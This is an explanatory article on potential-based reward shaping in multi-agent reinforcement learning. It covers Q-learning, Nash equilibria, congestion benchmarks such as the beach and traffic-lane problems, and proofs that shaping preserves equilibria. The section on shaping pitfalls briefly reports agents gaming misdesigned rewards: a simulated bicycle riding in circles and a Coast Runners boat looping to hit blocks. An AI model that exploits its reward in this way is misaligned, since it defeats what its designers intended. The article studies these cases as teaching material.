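# Potential-based reward shaping in multi-agent systems and its use in congestion problems

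## Learning agents, shared rewards and shaping rewards

Potential-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns how to act from numerical rewards. A designer who has some idea of which situations are desirable gives each one a score. Whenever the agent moves from one situation to another, it receives its ordinary reward plus the change in score. This addition is meant to speed up learning without changing what the agent eventually learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that it leaves the eventual behaviour unchanged for an agent that is alone in its environment.

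Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based reward shaping does not change the possible equilibria of a system in which several agents learn at once, but found in experiments that it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. This matters for congestion problems, in which many agents choose among beaches, lanes or roads whose value falls once too many agents use them. Agents that learn selfishly in these problems can settle into arrangements that serve the group badly, and a designer would want to steer them toward better ones.

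### How a single agent learns

The usual model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r. For a simulated driver, the state might be the current junction, the action might be which road to take next, and the reward might be the negative of the minutes spent on that road.

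A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. The agent's aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the return. With γ = 1, late rewards count as much as early ones, so the agent must normally be certain to reach an end state, or the return could grow without limit.

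In most applications the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards in advance, and has to learn from experience. Q-learning, the algorithm on which Devlin and Kudenko base their analysis, does this with a table. The entry Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

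Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the current estimate for turning right at a junction is 4, the turn brings a reward of 2, and the highest estimate for any action at the next junction is 5. With γ = 0.9, this step gives the turn a value of 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, which is 2.5 above the current estimate. With α = 0.1, the agent raises its estimate by a tenth of that difference, to 4.25. Over many such updates, information about a distant reward spreads back, one state at a time, to the choices that lead towards it.

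The agent also has to try actions that currently look poor, because its estimates may be wrong. It commonly takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε. Devlin's (2013) doctoral thesis, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists the conditions under which Q-learning reaches an optimal policy: the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, its exploration and learning rate must both fall to zero, and the next state must depend only on the current state and action. No practical run meets the first condition. More important for multi-agent systems, the last condition fails when the environment contains other learners whose actions the agent cannot see.

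### Several learners in one environment

A stochastic game extends the model to n agents. The agents act at the same time, their joint action (the list of their individual actions) changes a shared state, and each agent receives a reward from its own reward function. These functions are identical in a fully cooperative game, while in a fully competitive game between two players, one player's gain is the other's loss. General-sum games cover the cases in between.

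With several reward functions there is usually no single best policy to aim for, so researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Write Uᵢ for the return that agent i expects, πᵢ* for its equilibrium policy and π₋ᵢ* for the equilibrium policies of everybody else. The condition is that, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ,

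Uᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*)

A game may have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be a good outcome. For example, suppose two robots must each choose between a heavy crate and a light one, and lifting either crate takes both robots. Each robot earns 10 if both choose the heavy crate, 5 if both choose the light one, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing the heavy crate is an equilibrium, since a robot that switched alone would drop from 10 to 0. Both choosing the light crate is also an equilibrium, since a robot that switched alone would drop from 5 to 0, even though each robot earns half as much there as at the heavy crate.

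The simplest way to have agents learn in such a game is to make them independent learners, which means giving each one a single-agent algorithm such as Q-learning and letting it treat the others as part of its environment. The main alternative, the joint-action learner, keeps an estimate for every combination of the agents' actions. The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. A hundred agents with three actions each have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint actions in each state. A joint-action learner must also observe what the others did, and Devlin and Kudenko point out that self-interested agents may not agree to broadcast their choices. Larger applications have therefore mostly relied on independent learners.

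The drawback is that each agent's environment changes while it learns. In the crate game, suppose the second robot goes to the heavy crate one time in five. The heavy crate is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average to the first robot and the light crate 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the first robot learns to prefer the light one. If the second robot later goes to the heavy crate three times in five, the values become 6 and 2, and what the first robot has learned is out of date. The rules and the reward for every joint action have not changed, but the first robot's table has no column for its partner's action, so the same action in the same state now appears to give a different average reward.

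The example also illustrates how a group can get stuck. The heavy crate is the better choice for one robot only while the other goes there more than a third of the time. If early exploration leaves both robots below that level, each has good reason to choose the light crate more often, which strengthens the other's reason to do the same. Devlin and Kudenko write that independent learners will reach an equilibrium given enough time, though not necessarily the best one. The claim that they will reach one is probably too strong in general, since the usual convergence proof for Q-learning assumes a stationary environment, but the important point for shaping is that the equilibrium may not be the best. They also value faster learning in itself, because an agent that settles quickly on a policy can adapt better when the others change theirs. Learning tends to slow as agents are added, because the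 space of joint states and actions grows exponentially with their number.

### Local rewards, global rewards and credit assignment

The designer of a multi-agent system must also decide what each agent's reward should measure. The two common choices are a local reward (L), computed only from the resource the agent is using, and a global reward (G), which measures the performance of the whole system and is the same for every agent. On a road with several lanes, the local reward might measure how well traffic flows in the agent's own lane, and the global reward might measure the combined flow across all lanes.

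A local reward responds clearly to what the agent does. If the agent moves to an emptier lane, its reward goes up at once. But its arrival slows the other drivers in that lane, and its own reward hardly reflects their loss. Agents that all learn well from local rewards may therefore still produce a poor result together.

The global reward avoids this conflict, because whatever raises one agent's reward raises everybody's, but it is noisy. Suppose that 500 agents share one global reward and that one of them can add 0.5 to it by changing lanes. Suppose also that each of the other agents explores on 5 per cent of its turns, and that each exploratory move shifts the total by 0.5 up or down at random. About 25 agents explore in any round, and their combined effect on the reward has a standard deviation of roughly 2.5. This is five times the effect that the first agent is trying to detect, so the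 reward may well fall after a good choice or rise after a bad one. The agent would need to average about a hundred rounds to reduce the noise to half the size of the signal, and by then the other agents will have changed their policies.

The structural credit assignment problem is how to divide credit among agents. (The temporal problem, which a single learner also faces, is how to determine which of an agent's earlier actions led to a later reward.) Devlin adds the case of an action that helps another agent but not the one that took it. One response is to replace the agent's reward with a different one, such as the difference reward (D), which is the global reward minus what it would have been without the agent. Shaping instead keeps the agent's existing reward, here called the base reward, and adds the designer's knowledge to it.

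### The bicycle that rode in circles

In its general form, reward shaping replaces the base reward R with R + F, where F is an additional reward that the designer invents to guide learning. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it first gets there, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Small rewards along the way let it learn sooner whether it is making progress. Adding F requires no change to the learning algorithm or the environment, and designers can usually use it to convey something they know about the task that the agent would otherwise have to discover by trial and error.

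The standard warning about shaping rewards comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, who trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward whenever it was heading towards the goal. The physics of the bicycle contributed too, because circles of a certain size are very stable. Some later accounts, including Devlin's thesis, say the agent was rewarded for staying balanced, but Randløv and Alstrøm describe a reward for progress towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away.

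The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give an example in which a bonus meant to help the agent find the best policy replaces that policy with a worse one. Four states, s₁ to s₄, lie in a row with the goal beyond s₄. Each move between neighbouring states has a reward of −1, the final move into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward along the row. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so a round trip from s₁ to s₂ earns 1. Going straight to the goal from s₁ earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. An agent that shuttles between s₁ and s₂ exceeds this total after 107 round trips and can continue indefinitely.

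DeepMind (2020) describes a similar mistake in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. An agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to go round in circles hitting the blocks instead of finishing the race.

### Rewards from a potential

The fault in these designs is that the agent can collect a bonus, return to where it was, and collect the bonus again. The remedy that Ng and colleagues proposed is to charge the agent on the way back exactly what it earned on the way out. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), the shaping potential, which expresses how desirable that state is, and the additional reward for moving from s to s′ is

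F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses in its own updates.

Klassen gives the four states in the row potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. With γ = 1, each forward move still brings a bonus of 3, but each backward move now brings a penalty of 3. If the agent rides from s₁ to s₃ and back again, its shaping rewards are +3, +3, −3 and −3. These add up to zero, so the total reward for the trip equals the base reward of −4. The same cancellation happens in any loop. Along any path, the potential of each intermediate state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the potentials of the two end states remain. In a loop these are the same state, so they cancel too. The agent therefore still gets bonuses on the way to the goal, but it can no longer gain extra reward by going around in loops.

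The factor γ in the formula prevents an agent that discounts future rewards from profiting from the loop. With γ = 0.9, the move from s₁ to s₂ earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. The move back earns 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, but it comes one step later, so its discounted value at the start is −2.7, and the two cancel. If the designer left γ out of the formula, the bonus would be 3 and the discounted penalty 2.7, so the agent could again profit from the loop.

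In Q-learning, the shaping reward F is added to the base reward inside the brackets of the update. If the junction in the earlier example has a potential of 2 and the next one a potential of 5, then F = 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. This doubles the correction from 2.5 to 5, so the entry for turning right moves from 4 to 4.5 instead of 4.25.

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping does more than block profitable loops. For a single agent in a Markov decision process, a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it, whatever function the designer chooses for Φ. This is because shaping lowers the true value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. Conversely, they proved that if F is not potential-based, there are environments in which it makes the agent prefer a worse policy. A designer who knows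 nothing further about the environment therefore has no other safe choice of additional reward, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor.

A poor potential can therefore slow learning without changing which policies are best. A good potential is an estimate of the return the agent can still expect from each state. In one of Ng and colleagues' test problems, the agent crosses a square grid to the opposite corner. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected return from the remaining steps and can be calculated without first solving the problem.

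*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey that compares twelve families of shaping and related methods, still treats this result as the established guarantee for a potential that stays fixed during training. However, the theorem covers one agent and its optimal policy, and a stochastic game generally has no optimal policy to preserve. Researchers began using potential-based shaping with several learners before anyone had published an argument that it was safe there. Devlin and Kudenko set out to close this gap by using Nash equilibria in place of optimal policies.

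Work on congestion also uses the word "potential" in a sense unrelated to shaping. The shaping potential Φ assigns a score to each state, and the designer is free to choose it. A game potential is a single function derived from the game's payoffs. When one player switches action, the function changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. Congestion games have a game potential whether or not anyone shapes the rewards.

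## Resource selection and why selfish learners do badly at it

Road traffic, air traffic and network routing all involve many agents drawing on resources that work well only up to a certain load. Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems*, give a formal model of such problems. Each resource s has a weight wₛ, which expresses its importance, a capacity ψₛ, and a load xₛ, which is the number of agents using it at the moment. The resource is congested when xₛ is greater than ψₛ. Its value depends on these three numbers and on nothing else:

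L(s) = f(wₛ, ψₛ, xₛ)

Every agent using resource s receives L(s) as its local reward. The global reward is the sum of the values of all the resources:

G = Σₛ L(s)

G counts each resource once, however many agents use it, so it is not the sum of the agents' rewards, which would count L(s) once for every agent on s. This difference affects how to interpret the "best" outcome in the beach problem.

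### Rosenthal's theorem

In this model, an agent affects the others only by adding to the load on the resource it chooses, and it makes no difference which agent it is. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every game of this kind has at least one pure Nash equilibrium, in which each player picks a definite action instead of choosing at random. Rock-paper-scissors has none. In general, a player in a congestion game may use several resources at once, such as the roads that make up a route, and its payoff is the sum of the payoffs from those resources. This section needs only the simpler case, in which each agent picks one resource.

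The proof uses the game potential, written P here to keep it apart from the shaping potential Φ. Abdelraouf, Srivastava and Gupta (2026), in *Reward-Rate Congestion Games and Replicator—Dinkelbach Dynamics*, set out a version for rewards. If Lₛ(k) is what resource s pays each user when k agents use it, then

P = Σₛ [Lₛ(1) + Lₛ(2) + … + Lₛ(xₛ)]

P can be read as the total reward the agents would receive on arrival if they came to each resource one at a time. If one agent moves from resource s to resource t, the sum for s loses its last term and the sum for t gains a new one, so P changes by Lₜ(xₜ + 1) − Lₛ(xₛ), which is exactly the change in that agent's own reward. There are only finitely many ways to distribute the agents, so at least one distribution maximizes P, and no agent can gain by moving alone from such a distribution.

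The same argument shows how agents could find an equilibrium. If they switch one at a time, and only when they gain, every switch raises P, so no arrangement can recur and the switching must eventually stop. Independent learners switch at the same time and act on noisy estimates, so the argument does not guarantee that they will settle.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the equilibrium is good. P counts what each agent received when it arrived but not the harm that each arrival does to the agents already there, so a selfish move can raise P and lower G.

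### The price of anarchy

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed measuring how much harm selfish choice can do by the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum, known as the price of anarchy. Work on routing usually compares the total delay across all users. A ratio of 1 means that selfishness does no harm.

Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, illustrates the idea with an example of Pigou's. Many drivers travel between two towns by one of two roads. The first road always takes an hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it. The second road is never slower than the first, so at equilibrium everybody uses it and spends an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3. Roughgarden shows that 4/3 is the maximum for any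 network in which travel time on each road is a linear function of traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the whole. Steeper functions can cause much larger losses. If the second road takes xᵖ hours, the price of anarchy grows without limit as p increases.

When each player makes up a noticeable share of the traffic, one game can have several equilibria with different costs. In another of Roughgarden's examples, four players cross a triangle of roads, and each can go direct or take a detour through the third corner. The total cost is 4 if all go direct. If all take the detour, they congest one another's roads and the total rises to 10, but no player gains by switching alone. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, proves that this ratio of 5/2 is the worst possible for linear costs and players of equal size.

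In the triangle, the good outcome is already an equilibrium, so shaping only has to get the agents to learn that equilibrium instead of the other. In Pigou's example, no equilibrium is more efficient than another, so shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged cannot lead the agents to a better one.

### From the El Farol bar to beaches and traffic lanes

Much of the work on learning in congestion problems goes back to a puzzle in Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide independently whether to go to the bar, knowing only the attendance in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 go. Any forecast that they all share will be wrong, because if everyone expects a quiet night, everyone goes. Arthur gave each simulated person several forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the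 average of the last four weeks", and had each one act on whichever rule had recently been most accurate. Attendance averaged 60, although the rules in use kept changing.

Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, give each person who attends a positive payoff U if attendance is within the bar's threshold and a loss of C if it is over. Staying at home pays 0. With a threshold of 60, the pure equilibria are the outcomes in which exactly 60 people attend. There are about 10²⁸ ways to choose those 60, and the equilibrium condition doesn't determine which people go.

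Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, turned the single evening into a choice among seven nights. They also replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, x·exp(−x/c), for the value of a night with x visitors. A night was therefore worth little if the bar was too empty to be lively or too crowded to be pleasant.

The beach problem uses the same curve. In the version that Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe, tourists start the day at hotels along a beach. At each time step a tourist stays on its present section or moves to a neighbouring one. All sections have the same capacity ψ and a weight of 1, and a section with x tourists is worth

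L = x·exp(−x/ψ)

The value rises to a peak of ψ/e at x = ψ and then falls towards zero, so both almost empty and overcrowded sections are undesirable.

In the traffic lane problem, drivers move between neighbouring lanes in the same way, but the lanes differ in weight and capacity, and an uncrowded lane carries no penalty:

- L = w·exp(−1) if x ≤ ψ
- L = w·exp(−x/ψ) if x > ψ

In the scenario that Malialis and colleagues use, nine lanes have capacities of 167, 83, 33, 17, 9, 17, 33, 83 and 167, and weights of 1, 5, 10, 1, 5, 10, 1, 5 and 10. The capacities add up to 609, so 500 cars can fit without congesting any lane. Every arrangement without congestion has the highest possible global reward, 17.66, and an empty lane contributes as much to G as a full one.

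Selfish drivers do not produce such an arrangement. If each can choose any lane, a lane of weight 10 remains more attractive than an uncongested lane of weight 5 until its load is about 1.69 times its capacity, because 10·exp(−1.69) is about equal to 5·exp(−1). At equilibrium, about 365 cars use the three lanes of weight 10, which have a combined capacity of 217. The other 135 use the lanes of weight 5, and the lanes of weight 1 are empty. G is about 12.3.

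### One hundred agents on six sections

The beach problem is easiest to analyse if each agent makes one free choice of section instead of walking there step by step. Malialis and colleagues use an instance with 100 agents and six sections of capacity 6. The whole beach has room for 36, so some crowding is unavoidable. These are the values of a section at the loads that matter:

| Agents on the section | Value of the section (L) |
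|---|---|
| 5 | 2.173 |
| 6 | 2.207 |
| 7 | 2.180 |
| 15 | 1.231 |
| 16 | 1.112 |
| 17 | 1.000 |
| 18 | 0.896 |
| 70 | 0.0006 |

The best outcome puts 6 agents on each of five sections and the remaining 70 on the sixth. Its global reward is 5 × 2.207 + 0.0006, or 11.04.

This outcome is not stable under the local reward. An agent in the crowd receives 0.0006. If it moves to one of the good sections, that section then holds 7 agents, each of which receives 2.180. The agent that moved gains almost 2.18, but the six already there lose 0.027 each, and G falls by about 0.027. Other agents in the crowd have the same incentive to move, and they keep doing so until the sections are nearly equal.

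The process ends at the near-even split, with 17 agents on each of four sections and 16 on each of the other two. An agent on a section of 17 receives 1.000. It would still receive 1.000 if it moved to a section of 16, which would then have 17 agents, and it would receive 0.896 if it moved to another section of 17. An agent on a section of 16 receives 1.112 and would receive less on any other section. No agent gains by moving, so the split is an equilibrium. Its global reward is 4 × 1.000 + 2 × 1.112, or about 6.22.

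The near-even split is the only pure equilibrium, apart from versions of it with the sections swapped around. In any other division, the fullest section holds at least 17 agents, so each agent there receives 1.000 or less and can do better by moving to the emptiest section. The best outcome is therefore worth 1.77 times the only pure equilibrium. Rosenthal's potential P is about 89 at the best outcome and 168 at the near-even split, so it ranks the worse outcome higher.

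Potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria, so no choice of Φ can make the best outcome stable while L is the base reward. The designer has to either change the base reward or accept a value close to 6.22.

Giving every agent the global reward G does change the equilibria. Each agent's reward is now G, so no agent can gain by moving away from the arrangement where G is highest. From that arrangement, G falls by 0.027 if an agent leaves the crowd for a good section, by 0.034 if it leaves a good section for the crowd, and by 0.062 if it moves from one good section to another.

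The near-even split, however, is no longer an equilibrium. When an agent moves from one section of 17 to another, the section it leaves gains 0.112 and the one it joins loses 0.104, so G rises by 0.008. Beyond twice its capacity, a section's value falls more slowly with each added agent, so making such sections more unequal raises G. The best single move, from a section of 16 to one of 17, raises G by 0.016. A move between the two sections of 16 raises it by about 0.008, and a move from a section of 17 to one of 16 leaves it unchanged.

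A learner can exploit these gains only if it can detect them. While all 100 agents are still choosing at random, G averages about 6.5 and varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.16, twenty times the typical gain of 0.008. Even if the agents had settled on the near-even split and each explored on 5 per cent of its turns, the variation in G would be roughly 0.03, still more than three times the gain.

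The agents also have to coordinate, because any of the six sections can take the crowd and G rises substantially only if they crowd into the same one. If two agents swap sections, G doesn't change. The incentive is weakest near the even distribution, which is where agents choosing at random begin. It becomes much clearer once they have made some progress, since a section that has thinned out to 12 agents gains 0.13 in value from the next departure. The difference reward is meant to keep the stability of G without most of its noise.

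### Is sacrificing one section a sensible optimum?

Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when there are more agents than total capacity, the optimum in both benchmarks is to overcrowd one resource and keep the others at capacity. The overcrowded resource can be any section of the beach, but among traffic lanes it should be one that combines a low weight with a high capacity. With 1,000 cars in the scenario above, the best arrangement puts 558 in the first lane, which has a weight of 1 and a capacity of 167.

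On the beach, this optimum depends largely on the formula. A section's value can approach zero but never fall below it, so once the value is near zero, further arrivals do almost no damage. Adding a seventy-first agent to the crowd lowers that section's value by less than 0.0001. A real crowd can become dangerous, and the harm then grows with its size. The El Farol payoffs account for at least some of this harm, because visitors to an overcrowded bar end up worse off than if they had stayed at home. Agents in the beach problem cannot stay at home, and the sacrificed section in effect replaces that option.

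Rădulescu and colleagues object more generally that benchmarks of this kind often treat resources as independent. On a real road network, drivers who choose one route add to the load on every route that overlaps it. A designer may therefore be unable to confine congestion to one place, which the optimum requires.

The optimum also seems unfair, since thirty agents receive 2.21 each and seventy receive 0.0006. This inequality does not make the agents better off as a group. Each agent receives the full value of its section, and the rewards of all 100 agents add up to 66.3 at the optimum and 103.6 at the near-even split, which is the highest total any division can give. Taking turns in the crowd would not help either, since each agent would average 0.66 a day, against 1.04 if they spread out. Rădulescu and colleagues warn that selfish choice can lead to a tragedy of the commons, which harms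 the agents as well as the system. The beach problem, with rewards defined this way, is not an example of one. Its selfish agents do badly only by the standard of G, which counts each section's value once, however many agents are there.

Wolpert and colleagues avoided this oddity in one of their reward schemes by dividing each night's value equally among its visitors, so that the individual rewards add up to G. If the beach problem did the same, the near-even split would still be the selfish equilibrium, but the agents would now be worse off as a group, with a total reward of 6.22 instead of 11.04. Under the better split, the seventy agents in the crowd would still get practically nothing on any given day. If all the agents took turns in the crowd, each would average 0.11 a day instead of 0.06, but learners that each settle on a fixed section will not arrange this by themselves.

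The traffic lane problem is a stronger example against selfish choice, even with its rewards unchanged. With 500 cars, the drivers' rewards add up to about 927 at the selfish equilibrium. The total would be about 1,160 if the drivers filled the lanes of weight 10 exactly to capacity, then those of weight 5, and the remaining 108 cars took the lanes of weight 1. This arrangement would also maximize G, but G can be just as high when most of the space in the best lanes is unused, so a designer who cares about the drivers would need to aim for more than a high G.

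## Why potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged

Potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria of a game unchanged, so on the beach with local rewards, no shaping potential can make the best arrangement stable. The proof uses the same cancellation that stops a single agent from gaining extra reward by riding in circles. If the other agents keep their policies, shaping adds the same amount to any one agent's return, whatever that agent does.

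### The shaping rewards along a path

Suppose that agent i in a stochastic game receives shaping from a potential Φᵢ. Each agent may have a different potential, and Φᵢ may depend on the whole shared state, including the positions of the other agents. If the game passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, agent i's three shaping rewards, discounted back to the start, are

- γΦᵢ(s₁) − Φᵢ(s₀)
- γ²Φᵢ(s₂) − γΦᵢ(s₁)
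- γ³Φᵢ(s₃) − γ²Φᵢ(s₂)

The first term of each line reappears in the next line with a minus sign, so the total is γ³Φᵢ(s₃) − Φᵢ(s₀). *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a paper on shaping for navigation, writes out the same sum for a path of any length. After k steps, it is

γᵏΦᵢ(sₖ) − Φᵢ(s₀)

In a game that never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero if γ is less than 1 and the potential is bounded. With γ = 0.9 and no potential larger than 100, it is below 0.003 after a hundred steps. In a game that ends, the designer can remove the term by giving every final state a potential of zero. In both cases only −Φᵢ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot affect it because the game is already in s₀ when the agent first acts.

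Bahrpeyma points out that when γ is less than 1, an agent can still earn a positive shaping reward on every step around a cycle. If Φᵢ is −10 in every state and γ = 0.9, the agent earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on each step, forever. The discounted total is 10, which equals −Φᵢ(s₀), but the agent would earn the same total on any other path.

### From returns to equilibria

Shaping changes neither the available actions nor the transition probabilities. If all the agents follow a given joint policy, each path is therefore exactly as likely with shaping as without it. The return along every path falls by Φᵢ(s₀), so the expected return does too. Writing Uᵢ for agent i's expected return without shaping and U′ᵢ for its expected return with shaping,

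U′ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s₀)

for every joint policy. Now let agent i consider switching from πᵢ to another policy ρᵢ while the others keep theirs. Both returns fall by Φᵢ(s₀), so the difference between them stays the same:

U′ᵢ(ρᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − U′ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Uᵢ(ρᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Potential-based shaping does not change whether an agent gains by switching policies while the others keep theirs, so each agent has the same best responses as before. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response, so shaping neither creates nor destroys equilibria. This holds however many agents receive shaping, because one agent's shaping reward never enters another agent's return.

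This is essentially Devlin and Kudenko's proof, with one correction. They assume that a fixed joint policy generates a single sequence of states, actions and rewards, which is true only if the environment and the policies are deterministic. Taking the expectation over paths removes the need for this assumption. The argument also covers policies that depend on earlier events in the game, because the cancellation holds for any path, regardless of how the agents chose their actions.

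### A bad potential for one of two robots

Spreading the crate game over two steps shows how this works. On the first step, each robot goes to the heavy crate or the light one and receives no reward. On the second step, the robots try to lift and receive the same rewards as before: 10, 5 or 0. With γ = 0.9, these rewards are worth 9, 4.5 and 0 at the start.

Suppose that the designer gets the potential for robot 1 badly wrong and gives the highest score to the state in which the robots are apart. The start has a potential of 2, being together at the heavy crate 0, being together at the light crate 10, being apart 20, and the final state 0. Robot 2 receives no shaping. Robot 1's returns are then as follows, with every amount discounted to the start:

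| Position after the first step | Base return | Shaping on the first step | Shaping on the second step | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the heavy crate | 9 | −2 | 0 | 7 |
| Both at the light crate | 4.5 | 7 | −9 | 2.5 |
| Apart | 0 | 16 | −18 | −2 |

Robot 1 immediately earns 16 for choosing a different crate from its partner, but then loses 18, and every row ends up 2 lower than it was before shaping. With or without shaping, robot 1 would lose 9 by switching alone if both robots are choosing the heavy crate, and 4.5 if both are choosing the light crate. In the game's third equilibrium, each robot chooses the heavy crate with probability 1/3. Robot 1 then expects 3 from either crate before shaping and 1 afterwards, so it still has no reason to prefer one.

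If the designer instead gave robot 1 a bonus of 16 for ending up apart and never took it back, the outcomes would be worth 9, 4.5 and 16 to robot 1. Robot 1 would then do better by avoiding robot 2, while robot 2 would still do better by meeting it. Whatever definite choices they made, one of them would gain by switching, so the game would no longer have a pure equilibrium.

### Approximate equilibria, rankings and the team's optimum

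Learning agents rarely reach an exact equilibrium, partly because they keep exploring. A weaker requirement is an ε-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own policy alone. Shaping also preserves ε-equilibria, with the same ε, because it does not affect how much an agent gains from such a change. Klassen notes that a single agent's near-optimal policies likewise remain near-optimal.

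The uniform shift also preserves each agent's ranking of joint policies from a given start state, which is more than is needed to keep the equilibria unchanged. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets* (2021) makes the general point that preserving players' preferences is a stronger condition than preserving their best responses. In the original one-step crate game, for example, a designer could give robot 1 a bonus of 20 whenever robot 2 chooses the light crate. Robot 1 cannot affect this bonus, so its best responses stay the same. But it now receives 25 when both choose the light crate and 10 when both choose the heavy one, so it prefers what used to be the worse equilibrium. Potential-based shaping cannot reverse a preference in this way. If shaped agents settle on the worse equilibrium, the cause must be how they learned, since they would still be better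 off at the other one.

These comparisons assume that the game starts in the same state, or draws its start state from the same distribution. Returns from start states with different potentials shift by different amounts, so an agent's shaped returns may rank those states differently. Shaping also does not preserve the ratios between returns. If an equilibrium is worth 50, the optimum is worth 100 and the shift is −20, the shaped values are 30 and 80, and the ratio of optimum to equilibrium rises from 2 to 2.67. A researcher measuring the price of anarchy must therefore use the base rewards.

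When every agent's base reward is the global reward G, agent i's shaped return is the team's return minus Φᵢ(s₀). The joint policy that is best for the team therefore remains best for every agent, even if the designer gives each agent a different potential. It also remains an equilibrium, so the best arrangement under G in the beach problem stays stable for any choice of potentials.

Shaping also preserves a game potential, because this function measures how an agent's return changes when that agent alone switches policy, and shaping adds the same constant to the return before and after the switch. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) compares the two kinds of potential, noting that differences in the shaping potential cancel over time and differences in the game potential cancel across changes by one agent. A stochastic game with a game potential is called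 a Markov potential game, and games with a common reward are an example. Garrido-Merchán cites results showing that independent agents in such a game converge to a Nash equilibrium if each adjusts its policy along the gradient of its own return. Shaping keeps a game in this class. It also leaves the exact gradients unchanged, because the constant it adds to each return has zero gradient.

### A proof from action values

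Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) prove the same result by a different method in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, which was under review when Devlin and Kudenko's paper appeared. They work with Qᵢ(s, a) rather than adding up rewards along a path. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return that agent i expects if the agents take the joint action a in state s and then follow their equilibrium policies. For each state, these values form a payoff table like that of a one-step game, and the agents' choices in that state must be an equilibrium of the table.

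Let Vᵢ(s′) be the return agent i expects from the next state onwards. Then

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[Rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′)]

where E is the average over possible next states. Lu and colleagues subtract Φᵢ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦᵢ(s′) inside the brackets:

Qᵢ(s, a) − Φᵢ(s) = E[Rᵢ + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s) + γ(Vᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the base reward plus the shaping reward, so the line is the same equation for the shaped game, with every value lower by the potential of its state. In the table for state s, all of agent i's entries fall by the same amount, Φᵢ(s). The differences between them don't change, so the old equilibrium policies still form an equilibrium.

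Lu and colleagues write out only the proof that every equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the shaped one. The converse follows by the same argument, because removing a potential-based reward is the same as adding one with the potential −Φᵢ.

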